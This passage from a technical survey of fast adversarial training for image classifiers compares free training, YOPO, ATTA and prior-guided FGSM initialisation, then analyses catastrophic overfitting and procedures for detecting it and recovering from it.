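The simplest version adds a replay every three epochs. Over 12 epochs, each image gets 3 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 30 passes, compared with 40 for ten epochs of free training with four replays. The measured times, 5.8 and 7.8 minutes, have almost the same ratio. Another version adds a replay whenever training accuracy on the perturbed images exceeds 40%, but Wang and colleagues had to lower this threshold to 20% for CIFAR-100.

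M-DEAT replaces the threshold with a rule based on gradients. It sums the absolute values of the input gradient entries over an epoch, and adds a replay when the total rises above its level when the number of replays last changed. The gradients are already available, so the rule adds almost no computation. Wang and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that a small gradient means the attack has come close to a maximum. Their proof assumes that the loss has a point of zero gradient within reach of the attack. A linear loss has no such point, even though FGSM finds its exact maximum within the allowed perturbations. The rule is therefore better understood as a heuristic that works in their experiments.

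The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with a PreActResNet-18, including random-start FGSM.

| Training | Clean, short run | PGD-100, short run | Minutes | Clean, 50 epochs | PGD-100, 50 epochs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 78.45% | 43.86% | 5.6 | 81.99% | 45.77% | 40.3 |
| Free, m = 4 | 78.46% | 43.97% | 7.8 | 85.00% | 45.64% | 81.7 |
| Free, m = 8 | 74.56% | 44.11% | 15.7 | 81.22% | 48.14% | 163.2 |
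| M-DEAT | 79.88% | 43.38% | 6.0 | 84.57% | 47.81% | 100.5 |
| PGD-7 | 70.90% | 43.17% | 15.1 | 80.07% | 49.03% | 158.8 |

M-DEAT improves on a fixed number of replays in the long training run, where it nearly matches eight replays in about 60% of the training time and has higher clean accuracy. In the short training run, none of the replay methods is meaningfully better than random-start FGSM, which is also the fastest.

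### Several steps through the first layer

YOPO, the method of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, reuses a gradient from inside the network. Zhang and colleagues derive it from optimal control theory, but the chain rule is enough to explain it. Let p be the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output, and J the matrix of derivatives of that output with respect to the input. The input gradient is then

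$$\nabla_x L(x+\delta)=J(x+\delta)^{\top}\,p(x+\delta)$$

Computing p takes a full pass through the network, whereas J involves only the first layer. YOPO-m-n therefore computes p once and takes n attack steps with it:

1. Run a full pass at x + δ and store p.
2. Hold p fixed and repeat n times:

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta+\alpha\,J(x+\delta)^{\top}p\big)$$

3. Return to step 1 until the batch has had m rounds. Add up the weight gradients from all the rounds and update the weights once.

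YOPO-5-3 takes 15 attack steps with about the computation of five full passes. The weights don't change within a batch, so the stale quantity is p, which was computed at a perturbation up to n − 1 steps old. Free training is nearly the same as YOPO with n = 1, except that it updates the weights after every pass. YOPO again needs little extra memory, just enough for one batch of perturbations and first-layer gradients.

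Freezing p is accurate when p would hardly have changed, which requires the loss to be close to linear in the first layer's output over the distance the n steps cover. The loop still accounts for any curvature in the first layer. But many residual networks begin with a plain convolution, which is linear, so J is constant. If YOPO treats that convolution as the first layer, all n steps use the same input gradient, and together they end where a single step n times as long would. With sign steps of 2/255, YOPO-5-3 is then the same attack as five steps of 6/255.

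The two-pixel example shows how this can go wrong if we use its original curvature of 0.5, treat the first layer as linear, and have the attack take eight sign steps of 0.25 from the original image.

| Steps taken with each gradient | Full gradients | Final perturbation | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (PGD) | 8 | (1, −1) | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4 | (1, −1) | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2 | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0.7 |

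Using each gradient twice loses nothing here, because the weak pixel's sign doesn't change until after the second step. Using one gradient for all eight steps gives the FGSM result.

Zhang and colleagues report these CIFAR-10 results for a wide residual network, with test attacks of 20 PGD steps.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-3 | 90.07% | 39.18% | 1,134 |
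| PGD-10 | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 finished 5.7 times as fast as PGD-10 training, but it ran for 40 epochs and PGD training for 105. Per epoch it was 2.2 times as fast, as expected from using 5 passes instead of 11. The other factor of 2.6 comes from the shorter schedule. YOPO can probably train for fewer epochs partly because it uses the weight gradient from every pass, whereas PGD training uses only the last one. The experiment doesn't show how PGD training would have done in 40 epochs.

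The multi-step baseline also looks weak. Under PGD-20, Zhang and colleagues' PreActResNet-18 scored 41.61% with PGD-10 training and 44.72% with YOPO-5-3. De Jorge and colleagues later trained the same kind of network with PGD-10 and got 51.33% under a longer attack. *Adversarial Training for Free!* also responds to the comparison with its own method, reporting that free training with ten replays scored 48.03% using YOPO's network and batch size, practically the same as YOPO-5-3.

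On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where multi-step training typically uses 40 steps, YOPO-5-10 scored 96.27% under PGD-40, compared with 96.56% for PGD-40 training, and took about a fifth of the time. Simply reducing PGD training to 10 steps lowered the score to 77.00%.

### Carrying a perturbation into the next epoch

Free adversarial training repeats each minibatch several times in a row because its images otherwise wouldn't return until the next epoch. If an image's perturbation is still effective against the model by then, the repeats are unnecessary, and the attack can take one step per epoch, starting from the perturbation saved in the previous epoch.

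Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, 2019) tested whether attacks last that long. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and saved a copy after each of the three epochs before the final one. They then made adversarial examples against each copy and measured the error rates and losses these caused on that copy and on the final network. The ratios of the final network's values to the copy's were above 0.93 for all three copies. The ratios were lower between networks trained the same way from different random seeds, so the examples transfer especially well between neighbouring epochs of one run.

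They also measured how strong an attack becomes when its steps accumulate across epochs. On CIFAR-10, taking one step on each of the networks saved from ten epochs raised the loss as much as a 12-step PGD attack on the last network alone. On MNIST, 40 such steps matched 35-step PGD. The test shows that old steps remain useful. But because its networks came from ordinary multi-step training, it can't show whether a network trained on accumulated perturbations would learn to defeat them.

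Their training method, ATTA, stores a perturbed copy of every image and uses it as the starting point in the next epoch. ATTA-1 takes one attack step per epoch, so an update needs two passes, as in FGSM training. On CIFAR-10, the step is about half the perturbation budget, so a pixel's perturbation takes roughly two epochs to go from zero to the limit and about four to go from one limit to the other. The stored perturbation is one epoch old, or 391 weight updates with a batch size of 128, while in free training it is one update old. Early in training, the weights change too fast for old perturbations to be useful, so ATTA discards them all every ten epochs and starts again from slight random noise.

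Data augmentation is a bigger obstacle. CIFAR-10 training usually pads each image by four pixels on every side, cuts out a random 32-by-32 square and flips it half the time. A perturbation from the last epoch's square would then be a few pixels out of place, or mirrored. ATTA therefore stores the perturbation on the padded 40-by-40 image. It applies the new crop and flip to both image and perturbation, takes the attack step, and reverses the transformation before storing the result. On average, about 18% of the pixels in the new square lay outside the last one, so their perturbations are at least two epochs old.

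Zheng and colleagues tested how much this alignment matters for ATTA-1.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.53% | 41.64% |
| Used, perturbations not realigned | 91.65% | 42.55% |
| Used, perturbations realigned | 85.71% | 50.96% |

Realignment raises robust accuracy by more than eight points. The high clean accuracy in the middle row is another sign that the misplaced perturbations were a weak attack.

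In the main comparison, all with wide residual networks, ATTA-1 scored 50.96% and PGD-10 training scored 47.07%. ATTA-1 took 134 minutes instead of 2,027, but only part of this 15-fold speedup comes from reusing perturbations. PGD-1 training, which needs the same two passes per update as ATTA-1, took 435 minutes. Cutting the attack from ten steps to one therefore accounts for a factor of 4.7, and the remaining factor of 3.2 must come from differences in code and schedule. But PGD-1 training scored only 22.3%, so the accumulated perturbations clearly make a single step more effective.

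ATTA-1's lead in robustness over the PGD-10 network shrinks under a stronger attack. With 100 PGD steps, ATTA-1's accuracy fell to 48.18%, while the PGD-10 network's fell less, to 46.77%. When Zheng and colleagues combined the methods with TRADES, ATTA-1 reached 54.50% under PGD-20, compared with 56.6% for 10-step training. They could not get the published TRADES version of YOPO to converge.

Liu and colleagues independently developed a similar method. Their single-step epoch-iterative method takes one step of ε/n₁ per epoch, starting from the previous epoch's result, and returns to the original images after n₂ epochs. Measurements on networks trained with iterative attacks motivated this design. The intermediate perturbations were already strong after n₁ steps, so training on them should waste little.

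n₁ and n₂ determine how often the network trains on full-size perturbations. When both are 10, a pixel that always moves in one direction reaches the limit in the tenth epoch, just before the reset, so only two epochs in every 20 use a full-size perturbation. Raising n₂ to 20 increases that to 11. Liu and colleagues recommend making n₂ larger than n₁, which also gives pixels time to reverse direction. ATTA takes longer steps, so its perturbations reach full size sooner. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report up to 76% less training time than with iterative attacks, with a loss in accuracy of less than 3.8%.

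### Starting points from past perturbations

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, turned to old perturbations for stability as well as for strength. They followed the attack's success rate during training on CIFAR-10. It dropped sharply at the 20th epoch with plain FGSM and at the 74th with a random start, and robustness collapsed at the same time. PGD-2 training lasted all 110 epochs. Since PGD-2 amounts to FGSM from a starting point that is already adversarial, they looked for such starting points among perturbations that training had already computed. Their method, FGSM-PGI, has three variants:

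- FGSM-BP starts from the previous batch's perturbations, which belong to other images.
- FGSM-EP starts from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch, much as ATTA-1 does.
- FGSM-MEP also keeps a running total of the gradient signs for each image, and uses it to choose the next start.

For FGSM-MEP, let η be the stored start and s the sign of the input gradient at x + η. The method computes

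$$h\leftarrow\mu h+s,\qquad \delta=\Pi_\varepsilon(\eta+\alpha s),\qquad \eta\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\eta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(h)\big)$$

where δ is the perturbation for training and h is the running total. Jia and colleagues set μ to 0.3. At that value, all the past signs together contribute at most 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + …, or about 0.43, and can never outweigh the newest sign, which counts as 1. So sign(h) always equals s, apart from pixels with a gradient of exactly zero, and the new start η is simply δ. Taken literally, the formulas make FGSM-MEP the same as FGSM-EP. Its better results must have another cause, such as chance or a difference between the formulas and the code.

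All three variants normally come with an extra term in the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\big\|f(x+\delta)-f(x+\eta)\big\|_2^2$$

Here f is the network's output and λ is 10. The term penalises changes in the output between the start and end of the attack step, which favours a smoother loss surface. Jia and colleagues tested the starting points with and without this term, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the best checkpoint (the one with the highest accuracy under PGD-10) and the last.

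| Starting point | Best, no extra term | Last, no extra term | Best, with the term | Last, with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.07% | 0.00% | 46.80% | 46.80% |
| Previous batch (FGSM-BP) | 43.30% | 42.08% | 47.47% | 47.17% |
| Previous epoch (FGSM-EP) | 43.39% | 42.84% | 47.94% | 46.83% |
| Running total (FGSM-MEP) | 43.99% | 43.26% | 49.00% | 49.00% |

Either change alone prevents the collapse. The extra term improves robustness more, since it brings even a random start to 46.80%, and a better start then adds between 0.7 and 2.2 points at the best checkpoint. Early-stopped multi-step training scored 48.68%, so FGSM-MEP matches it only with the extra term. Multi-step training was run without that term and might also have improved with it.

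Reusing perturbations needs no extra gradients, and training took 51 minutes with any of the starts, including the random one. The extra term raised this to 73 minutes, still far below the 265 minutes for multi-step training. Jia and colleagues describe their method as about three times as fast as free training with eight replays. Their free-training run took 215 minutes, about four times as long as random-start FGSM. This matches the ratio of eight passes to two, which suggests that they didn't reduce the number of epochs to offset the replays. If they had, free training would have been faster than their method.

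Their theoretical argument adds little, because its bound on the length of the perturbation assumes that the attack step has a Euclidean length of at most ε. A sign step changes every input by α, so its length is α√d, where d is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, the assumption holds only if α is below ε/55, which is far too short for a single-step attack.

### Memory and shared perturbations

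Storing a perturbation for every image is practical on small datasets, but ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, which networks usually process at 224 by 224 pixels. The table gives the number of stored values, with batches of 128 for CIFAR-10 and 256 for ImageNet.

| Stored perturbations | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One per image | 154 million | 193 billion |
| One per image in a batch | 0.4 million | 39 million |
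| One per class | 31,000 | 151 million |
| One for all images | 3,072 | 151,000 |

At four bytes per value, storing one perturbation per image takes about 0.6 GB for CIFAR-10 and 770 GB for ImageNet. ATTA's padding increases this by more than half on CIFAR-10, and FGSM-MEP's running total doubles it. Jia and colleagues used only FGSM-BP on ImageNet because of this storage requirement. Storing perturbations for ImageNet is still possible, because they don't have to fit on the graphics card. Zheng and colleagues trained a two-step version of ATTA on ImageNet in 97 hours with a single RTX 2080 Ti. At 2/255, it matched the robustness of free training with four replays, but its clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower.

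On ImageNet at 8/255, the robustness of random-start FGSM collapsed to zero. FGSM-BP avoided this collapse, but its accuracy was only 21.76% under PGD-10 and 14.33% under PGD-50. At 2/255 the two methods were within half a point of each other, and FGSM-BP with its extra loss term took 64 hours instead of 45.

On CIFAR-10 without the extra term, FGSM-BP did almost as well as FGSM-EP, although its starting points came from other images. Starting from an image's own earlier perturbation therefore seems to matter less than one might expect, possibly because perturbations for different images have a lot in common. Researchers have long known of universal adversarial perturbations, single perturbations that fool a network on many images.

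In 2024, Pan, Li and Yao proposed FGSM-UAP, which uses universal perturbations as starting points. They argue that epoch-based methods already use nearly universal perturbations, because augmentation changes an image every time it returns, so a perturbation built up over many epochs has to work on many versions of the image. FGSM-UAP shares perturbations across different images, and its variants keep one for the whole dataset, one for each class, or one for each group of images with similar features. Pan, Li and Yao report a better balance of robustness, computation and memory than with earlier starting points. With one perturbation per class, ImageNet needs about as much storage as CIFAR-10 does with one per image. However, a shared starting point can't record which pixels reversed direction in a particular image, so the single new gradient has to supply everything specific to that image.

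## Sudden loss of robustness: how to recognise it and recover

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) defines catastrophic overfitting as a sudden rise, at some point in training, in accuracy under the training attack while accuracy under a stronger attack suddenly falls. This happens on both training and test images, so the network has overfitted to an attack rather than to particular images.

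Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also produced a collapse by training with a single step of DeepFool, an attack that moves towards an estimate of the nearest decision boundary, instead of FGSM. After the FGSM collapse, small steps fooled the network more often than full ones, which fits the boundary distortion that Kim and colleagues described. After the DeepFool collapse, larger perturbations still fooled the network more often, but the ones DeepFool generated had become too small to fool it.

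### What the accuracy figures show

Single-step methods collapse easily at a budget of 16/255. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at this budget and compared the final checkpoint with the one that had the highest PGD-10 accuracy.

| Training and checkpoint | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
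|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, best | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% | 17.85% | 12.63% |
| Random start, final | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-MEP, best | 30.83% | 25.69% | 23.09% | 21.49% | 18.78% |
| FGSM-MEP, final | 88.07% | 80.03% | 11.40% | 3.74% | 0.08% |

Someone who logs only clean and FGSM accuracy would think training had improved enormously. The last row also shows that a network with no robustness can still appear somewhat robust under PGD-10.

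Multi-step training has a milder problem called robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines gradually late in training. When Li, Wu and colleagues trained with PGD-10 for 200 epochs (*Subspace Adversarial Training*, 2021), accuracy under PGD-20 fell from a best of 51.09% to 42.92% at the end. Keeping the best checkpoint avoids most of that loss. After a catastrophic collapse, however, even the best checkpoint may be poor because it comes from too early in training.

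### The collapse at 100-batch resolution

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to examine what happens within the epoch of the collapse. The training code saved the raw weights and their running average (EMA) every 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 with each of three random seeds. The table compares the last save before the collapse with the next one.

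| Measurement | Raw weights before | Raw weights 100 batches later | Averaged weights throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | – |
| Cosine between training attack and PGD-10 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

When Pan repeated the training and saved weights every 25 batches, the loss of robustness took about 75 batches. Robust accuracy measured with three-step PGD, using steps of 2/255, was 86% and still rising while PGD-10 was defeating the network. Three such steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255, which leaves little room to correct for a misleading first gradient.

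Clean accuracy doesn't always rise when robustness collapses. Li, Wu and colleagues saw clean accuracy on training images collapse together with robustness, though they used a random start. Pan recalibrated batch normalisation before each test, which could hide a temporary drop of this kind. Batch normalisation rescales a network's activations using running statistics from training, and after a collapse the statistics of attacked images may suit clean images badly.

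The collapse may give a short warning. In Pan's finer measurements, the cosine between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the cosine was still 0.82 at the last healthy save. The curves showing this decline are smoothed, which can make a sudden drop look gradual, so the true warning may be shorter. Teymourian and colleagues' PertAlign gave about 50 batches of warning. Logs with one entry per epoch are unreliable, since statistical warning signs appeared before only 3 of 11 collapses in published benchmark runs. A gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy isn't a reliable sign either, because healthy runs can have gaps of 15 points.

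Some images lose their robustness earlier than others. Pan followed 1,000 validation images and found that 16% of the initially robust ones failed at least 100 batches before the median. The correct class in these images tended to have only a small lead over the runner-up. In a second, independent run, images lost their robustness in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

### Does the training loss notice?

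Pan's explanation is that the weights drift in a direction that destroys robustness but barely changes the training loss. To test this, Pan took 12 pairs of raw weights w and averaged weights w̄ from around the collapse and evaluated networks on the straight line between them:

$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w)$$

The training loss, with the attack recomputed at each point, stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every line. For the pairs saved after the collapse, moving from the averaged to the raw weights removed 69–77% of the accuracy under PGD-10, and the accuracy curve bent sharply at an α of about 0.6 to 0.8. Where the loss is flat, its gradient is close to zero, so training does not push the weights back.

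A 7.5% change in loss is larger than it sounds. Pan's protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which trains the network to spread some probability over the wrong classes. Under the usual definition, the lowest possible cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 is then 1.44, while giving all ten classes equal probability yields 2.30. At a loss of 1.8, 7.5% is 0.135, about a sixth of the gap between those two values. Pan also found that the collapsed weights had no lower loss than the averaged ones, but averaging often lowers the loss by itself. Comparing raw weights from before and after the collapse would be a fairer test of whether training gained anything.

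The evidence for flatness is better than the evidence that the drift is random. If the drift were random, the timing of the collapse should vary widely, but all three seeds collapsed within a few epochs of each other. Pan accepts that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent bias. The two-pixel example suggests a source for this bias, since adding curvature kept lowering the FGSM loss after the true worst-case loss had begun to rise.

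Pan's informal argument that averaging helps by cancelling random drift also has a gap. If each of T updates adds an independent random step with variance σ², the raw displacement has variance σ²T, and averaging all the positions only reduces this to about σ²T/3.

A simpler explanation for the average's survival is that it lags behind the raw weights. Suppose the raw weights jump to a new position and stay there. With a decay of 0.9995, the average has moved 5% of the way after 100 updates, 17% after one epoch and 32% after two. It would take nearly five epochs to reach 60%, where the bend in Pan's curves begins. In the benchmark runs on CIFAR-10, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the raw weights in 4 of 11 cases and survived to the end of training in the other 7. On CIFAR-100, it collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check, sometimes only one epoch after the raw weights.

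### Resetting to the averaged weights

Pan's remedy uses the averaged weights while they are still good. After each epoch, the training code measures the raw weights' PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below the best so far, the code overwrites the raw weights with the averaged ones and continues training. Resets must be at least three epochs apart, and a run can have at most five.

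The threshold is based on a gap between healthy training and collapse. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy was never more than 6.5 points below its best, and the first bad epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below. Pan tried several thresholds on CIFAR-10.

| Threshold | AutoAttack accuracy, one figure per seed |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 50.42%, 49.90%, 50.54% |
| 5 points | 50.72%, 50.43%, 50.57%, 50.63% |
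| 8 points | 50.19%, 50.40%, 50.61%, 50.60% |
| 10 points | 7.94% |
| 12 points | 50.40%, 7.84% |

The same run scored 50.61% with a threshold of 8 and 7.94% with a threshold of 10. The two versions were identical through epoch 18. The lower threshold triggered a reset at the first bad epoch, and the higher one triggered it an epoch later, when some of the damage had already affected the average. A threshold of 3 caused two to five unnecessary resets per run but reduced accuracy very little, so setting the threshold too low seems much safer than setting it too high.

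Control runs show that the reset itself rescues training. Resetting the same seed at epoch 18, without an alarm, gave 49.99%. Switching to a different loss at the alarm, without a reset, gave 7.05%. Pulling the weights gently towards their average throughout training failed on one of five seeds, and a pull 2.5 times as strong ruined training.

These results come from a single-step method with extra loss terms that tie the outputs for clean and attacked images together, not from plain FGSM training. Without the reset, two of the method's four seeds collapsed. The reset didn't work well with plain FGSM, the method on which Pan measured the drift in detail. It gave only 38.34%, about what a good early checkpoint of the averaged weights achieves without it. When Pan removed the limits on resets, the code made 68 of them in 100 epochs, each time to an average that was itself getting worse.

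The number of runs is also small. None of the four guarded CIFAR-10 runs ended in collapse, but Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. Only one of the four needed the reset, and on CIFAR-100 the reset never triggered in the runs with the final settings.

One unguarded run collapsed without any visible drop in validation accuracy. Its PGD-10 accuracy on validation images stayed at 59.2% and its attack cosine at 0.85, while its PGD-50 accuracy on test images fell to 25.6%. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the validation distribution. But the network never trained on those images, and the two measurements used different attacks as well as different images. Masked gradients could produce the same gap if they defeat a ten-step attack more often than a fifty-step one. The run did have a clean accuracy of 92.6%, compared with about 80% in healthy runs,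 and a jump that large is a good reason to try a stronger attack.

### Returning to PGD for a few batches

Li and colleagues found in 2020 that some collapses are too brief to appear in epoch-level logs. When they tested random-start FGSM every ten batches near the end of training, even a run that looked stable suddenly lost robustness, then recovered within a few batches. They think the random start works because it sometimes restores a useful attack direction after a collapse. But when they trained with 25 seeds and a schedule that held the learning rate high for 50 epochs, every run collapsed permanently before epoch 70.

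Their remedy is to help the recovery along with PGD:

1. Every 20 batches, measure PGD accuracy on a random batch of validation images.
2. If accuracy has fallen by more than 10 points since the last check, train on PGD-10 examples for the next 20 batches.
3. Return to random-start FGSM once accuracy has recovered.

On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, this reached 48.43% under PGD-50 in 28 minutes. Random-start FGSM, on a shorter schedule that avoids the collapse, reached 46.14% in 12 minutes, and PGD training reached 51.74% in 166 minutes. The recovered robustness seems to be real, because immediately after one recovery the network scored 39.41% under PGD-50 and 38.68% under FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation.

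Returning to PGD also worked with plain FGSM, although collapses were more frequent without the random start. Unlike Pan's reset, which depends on a good average of the weights, this method can work even when there are no good weights to go back to, because PGD still supplies useful training examples.

The 10-point alarm can also go off by chance. If each check uses a new batch of 128 images and true accuracy is 50%, random variation produces a drop that large about 5% of the time, or roughly once per epoch with nearly 20 checks. A false alarm only adds the computation for 20 PGD batches, and testing the same images every time would make false alarms rarer.

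Li and colleagues also used the method as a warm-up, switching permanently to PGD after 70 epochs. This reached 53.09% in 41 minutes, better than training with PGD throughout. As with DEAT, a weaker attack seems to be enough early in training.

### Counting sign changes with a two-step attack

A two-step attack is too weak to measure robustness after a collapse, but its path can still reveal one. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, use an attack based on the Frank-Wolfe method. At each step, it computes the corner of the budget to which FGSM would go from the current point, and moves part of the way there:

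$$\delta\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,\delta+\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first step has γ = 1, so it lands on the FGSM corner. The final perturbation is a weighted average of the corners chosen at each step. If no component of the gradient changes sign between steps, the corners are all the same and the perturbation has the greatest possible Euclidean length, ε√d for d inputs. Sign changes make it shorter. The distortion ratio is the perturbation's length divided by ε√d.

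For two steps, the ratio depends only on the share q of inputs whose gradient changes sign. If the second corner gets two-thirds of the weight, then

$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\varepsilon\sqrt d}=\sqrt{1-\tfrac{8}{9}\,q}$$

which is 0.95 when a tenth of the signs change and 0.75 when half do. In the two-pixel example with a curvature of 0.5, the attack first goes to (1, 1), finds that the weak pixel's gradient has turned negative, and ends at (1, −⅓). One of the two signs has changed, so the ratio is 0.75. The gain in loss is 1.1, compared with 0.7 for FGSM.

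Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found that attacks on robust networks had ratios close to 1, while attacks on ordinary networks had lower ratios. During FGSM training on CIFAR-10, the ratio dropped as robustness collapsed. The drop was visible even with a two-step attack that fooled the network on only 16% of images, a success rate that alone would have suggested good robustness. The ratio is useless for PGD because large enough steps push every pixel to the edge of the budget regardless of the gradients.

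Their training method uses the ratio to choose the number of attack steps. At the start of each epoch, it runs the two-step attack on a few batches. If the average ratio is below a threshold, it adds two steps for the rest of the epoch, and otherwise it halves the number of steps. They report training times similar to those of single-step methods and better robustness than several of them. A collapse can take as few as 75 batches, so one that begins just after the check would go unnoticed until the next epoch. The extra steps could then help the network recover.

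### Keeping the weights in a subspace

Li, Wu and colleagues restrict the values the weights can take. They measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for each image in a fixed batch. The average size of these gradients stayed nearly constant until the collapse in epoch 64, then rose sharply. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 before that epoch delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

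Their method first runs ordinary single-step training and saves the weights twice per epoch, using only epochs from before the collapse. It then finds the directions in which these saved weights vary most, 80 of them for CIFAR-10. Finally, it goes back to the initial weights and trains again, projecting every update onto those directions. If the columns of P are the directions and g is the weight gradient, the update is

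$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,P\,(P^{\top}g)$$

With random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10, training in the subspace raised the final accuracy under PGD-50 from 0.00% to 47.88%, and that of the best checkpoint from 39.95% to 48.22%. Both phases together took 1.0 hour, compared with 1.6 hours for the full 200-epoch unrestricted run. The method still needs a check for collapse in the first phase, because a subspace built from collapsed weights could include the direction it is meant to exclude.

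This result supports Pan's view that a collapse moves the weights in a new direction. But it doesn't fit Pan's sketch of how a flat direction might arise, in which the network becomes so confident in the correct class that the gradients vanish. The measured gradients of individual images grew instead. The average loss can still be flat if those large gradients point in different directions and cancel.

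### The backdoor explanation

Zhao and colleagues argue that catastrophic overfitting works similarly to a backdoor, a hidden response that someone plants in a network by adding a pattern, the trigger, to some training images. A network with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears, then predicts the planted class. In catastrophic overfitting, the perturbation may reveal the class through a weak pattern, as in the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found. According to Zhao and colleagues, the network learns to recognise this pattern through a separate pathway and stops needing robust features.

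Zhao and colleagues' main evidence is that treatments designed for backdoors also work here. At 16/255, whenever random-start training collapsed, they fine-tuned the network on clean images for one epoch. All three runs finished with their robustness intact, at 15.11% under AutoAttack, although the collapse tended to come back after a single treatment. They also found that collapsed networks have some weights far from their layer's average size. A steep penalty on these outliers kept all three runs stable, with a final score of 15.70%. Ordinary weight decay didn't prevent the collapse, and clipping the outliers worked only some of the time.

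Both treatments would also make sense under the drift account. Clean training could move the weights out of the bad region, and a penalty on extreme weights could keep them from entering it.

A more specific experiment penalised perturbations for resembling the average perturbation of their class, and this also prevented collapse. The penalty used must differ from the written formula, which acts on the sign of the gradient. The sign function has zero derivative almost everywhere, so the penalty as written would have no effect on the weight updates.

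Comparing accuracy on attacked and clean images is a better way to tell the two explanations apart. If the perturbation works as a trigger, it should help the network and make accuracy higher on FGSM images than on clean ones. If the attack has merely become harmless, accuracy should be about the same or slightly lower. In the collapsed CIFAR-10 networks in the first table, accuracy was 4 to 8 points lower on FGSM test images than on clean ones. But Zhao and colleagues report equal or higher accuracy on attacked training images, so a trigger may help with images the network has already seen.

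Pan's measurements are also evidence against a small, separate pathway. Restoring healthy weights in the layers with the largest share of the weight change raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% originally. The damage seems to be spread through the network, but a pathway made of scattered individual weights is still possible. Pan also used a different attack and half the budget.

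On balance, the drift account has more direct evidence, at least for plain FGSM at 8/255. The decisive test would be to add the perturbation from an image of one class to an image of another and see whether the model predicts the first class. Zhao and colleagues leave extracting the triggers to future work.

### A monitoring procedure

The following procedure combines parts that these studies tested separately. The figures assume CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 and batches of 128 images.

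1. **Before training:** Set aside 1,000 training images and keep a running average of the weights. Save the raw and averaged weights at least once per epoch.
2. **Every 100 batches:** Run PGD-10 with steps of 2/255 on one fixed batch of the held-out images, with the same starting noise each time. Log accuracy on the clean and FGSM versions too. The PGD check takes about 10 passes against 200 for training, an overhead of 5%. Li and colleagues' interval of 20 batches would raise this to 25%.
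3. **Every epoch:** Run the same attack on all 1,000 images, which adds about 10%. Compare the result with the best so far, not just with the previous epoch, so that a slow decline also shows up.
4. **Alongside these checks:** Log PertAlign or the two-step distortion ratio. A fall in either is a reason to run the full PGD check at once.

An accuracy drop of 15 points on the small batch, or 5 to 8 points on the full set, should count as an alarm. A sudden jump in clean or FGSM accuracy should too, even if PGD-10 accuracy looks normal. In that case, training should pause until the model has been tested with PGD-50 using several random starts, or with AutoAttack on a few hundred images.

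If the alarm is real, the first step is to recalibrate the averaged weights' batch normalisation on a few thousand training images, then test those weights with PGD. The recalibration is needed because Pan found that averaged weights with out-of-date statistics score no better than chance. If the averaged weights are still robust, they replace the raw weights. Otherwise, the model goes back to the last healthy save. Training then continues with PGD-10 for at least 20 batches and returns to the single-step attack only when accuracy has recovered.

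Repeated alarms mean that the single-step method doesn't suit the network or the budget. A shorter attack step or more starting noise may fix this. If not, the rest of the run should use PGD. The checkpoint that will be used needs a full AutoAttack evaluation regardless of how training went, since PGD-10 can miss a collapse.

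## Changing the loss so that one step stays accurate

FGSM training lowers the loss at the one point its attack reaches, and nothing in the training objective limits how much the attack misses. Several methods keep the single-step attack and add a penalty R to the loss to discourage this:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\lambda R(\theta,x)$$

The weight λ sets how strongly the penalty counts.

### How one filter can defeat FGSM

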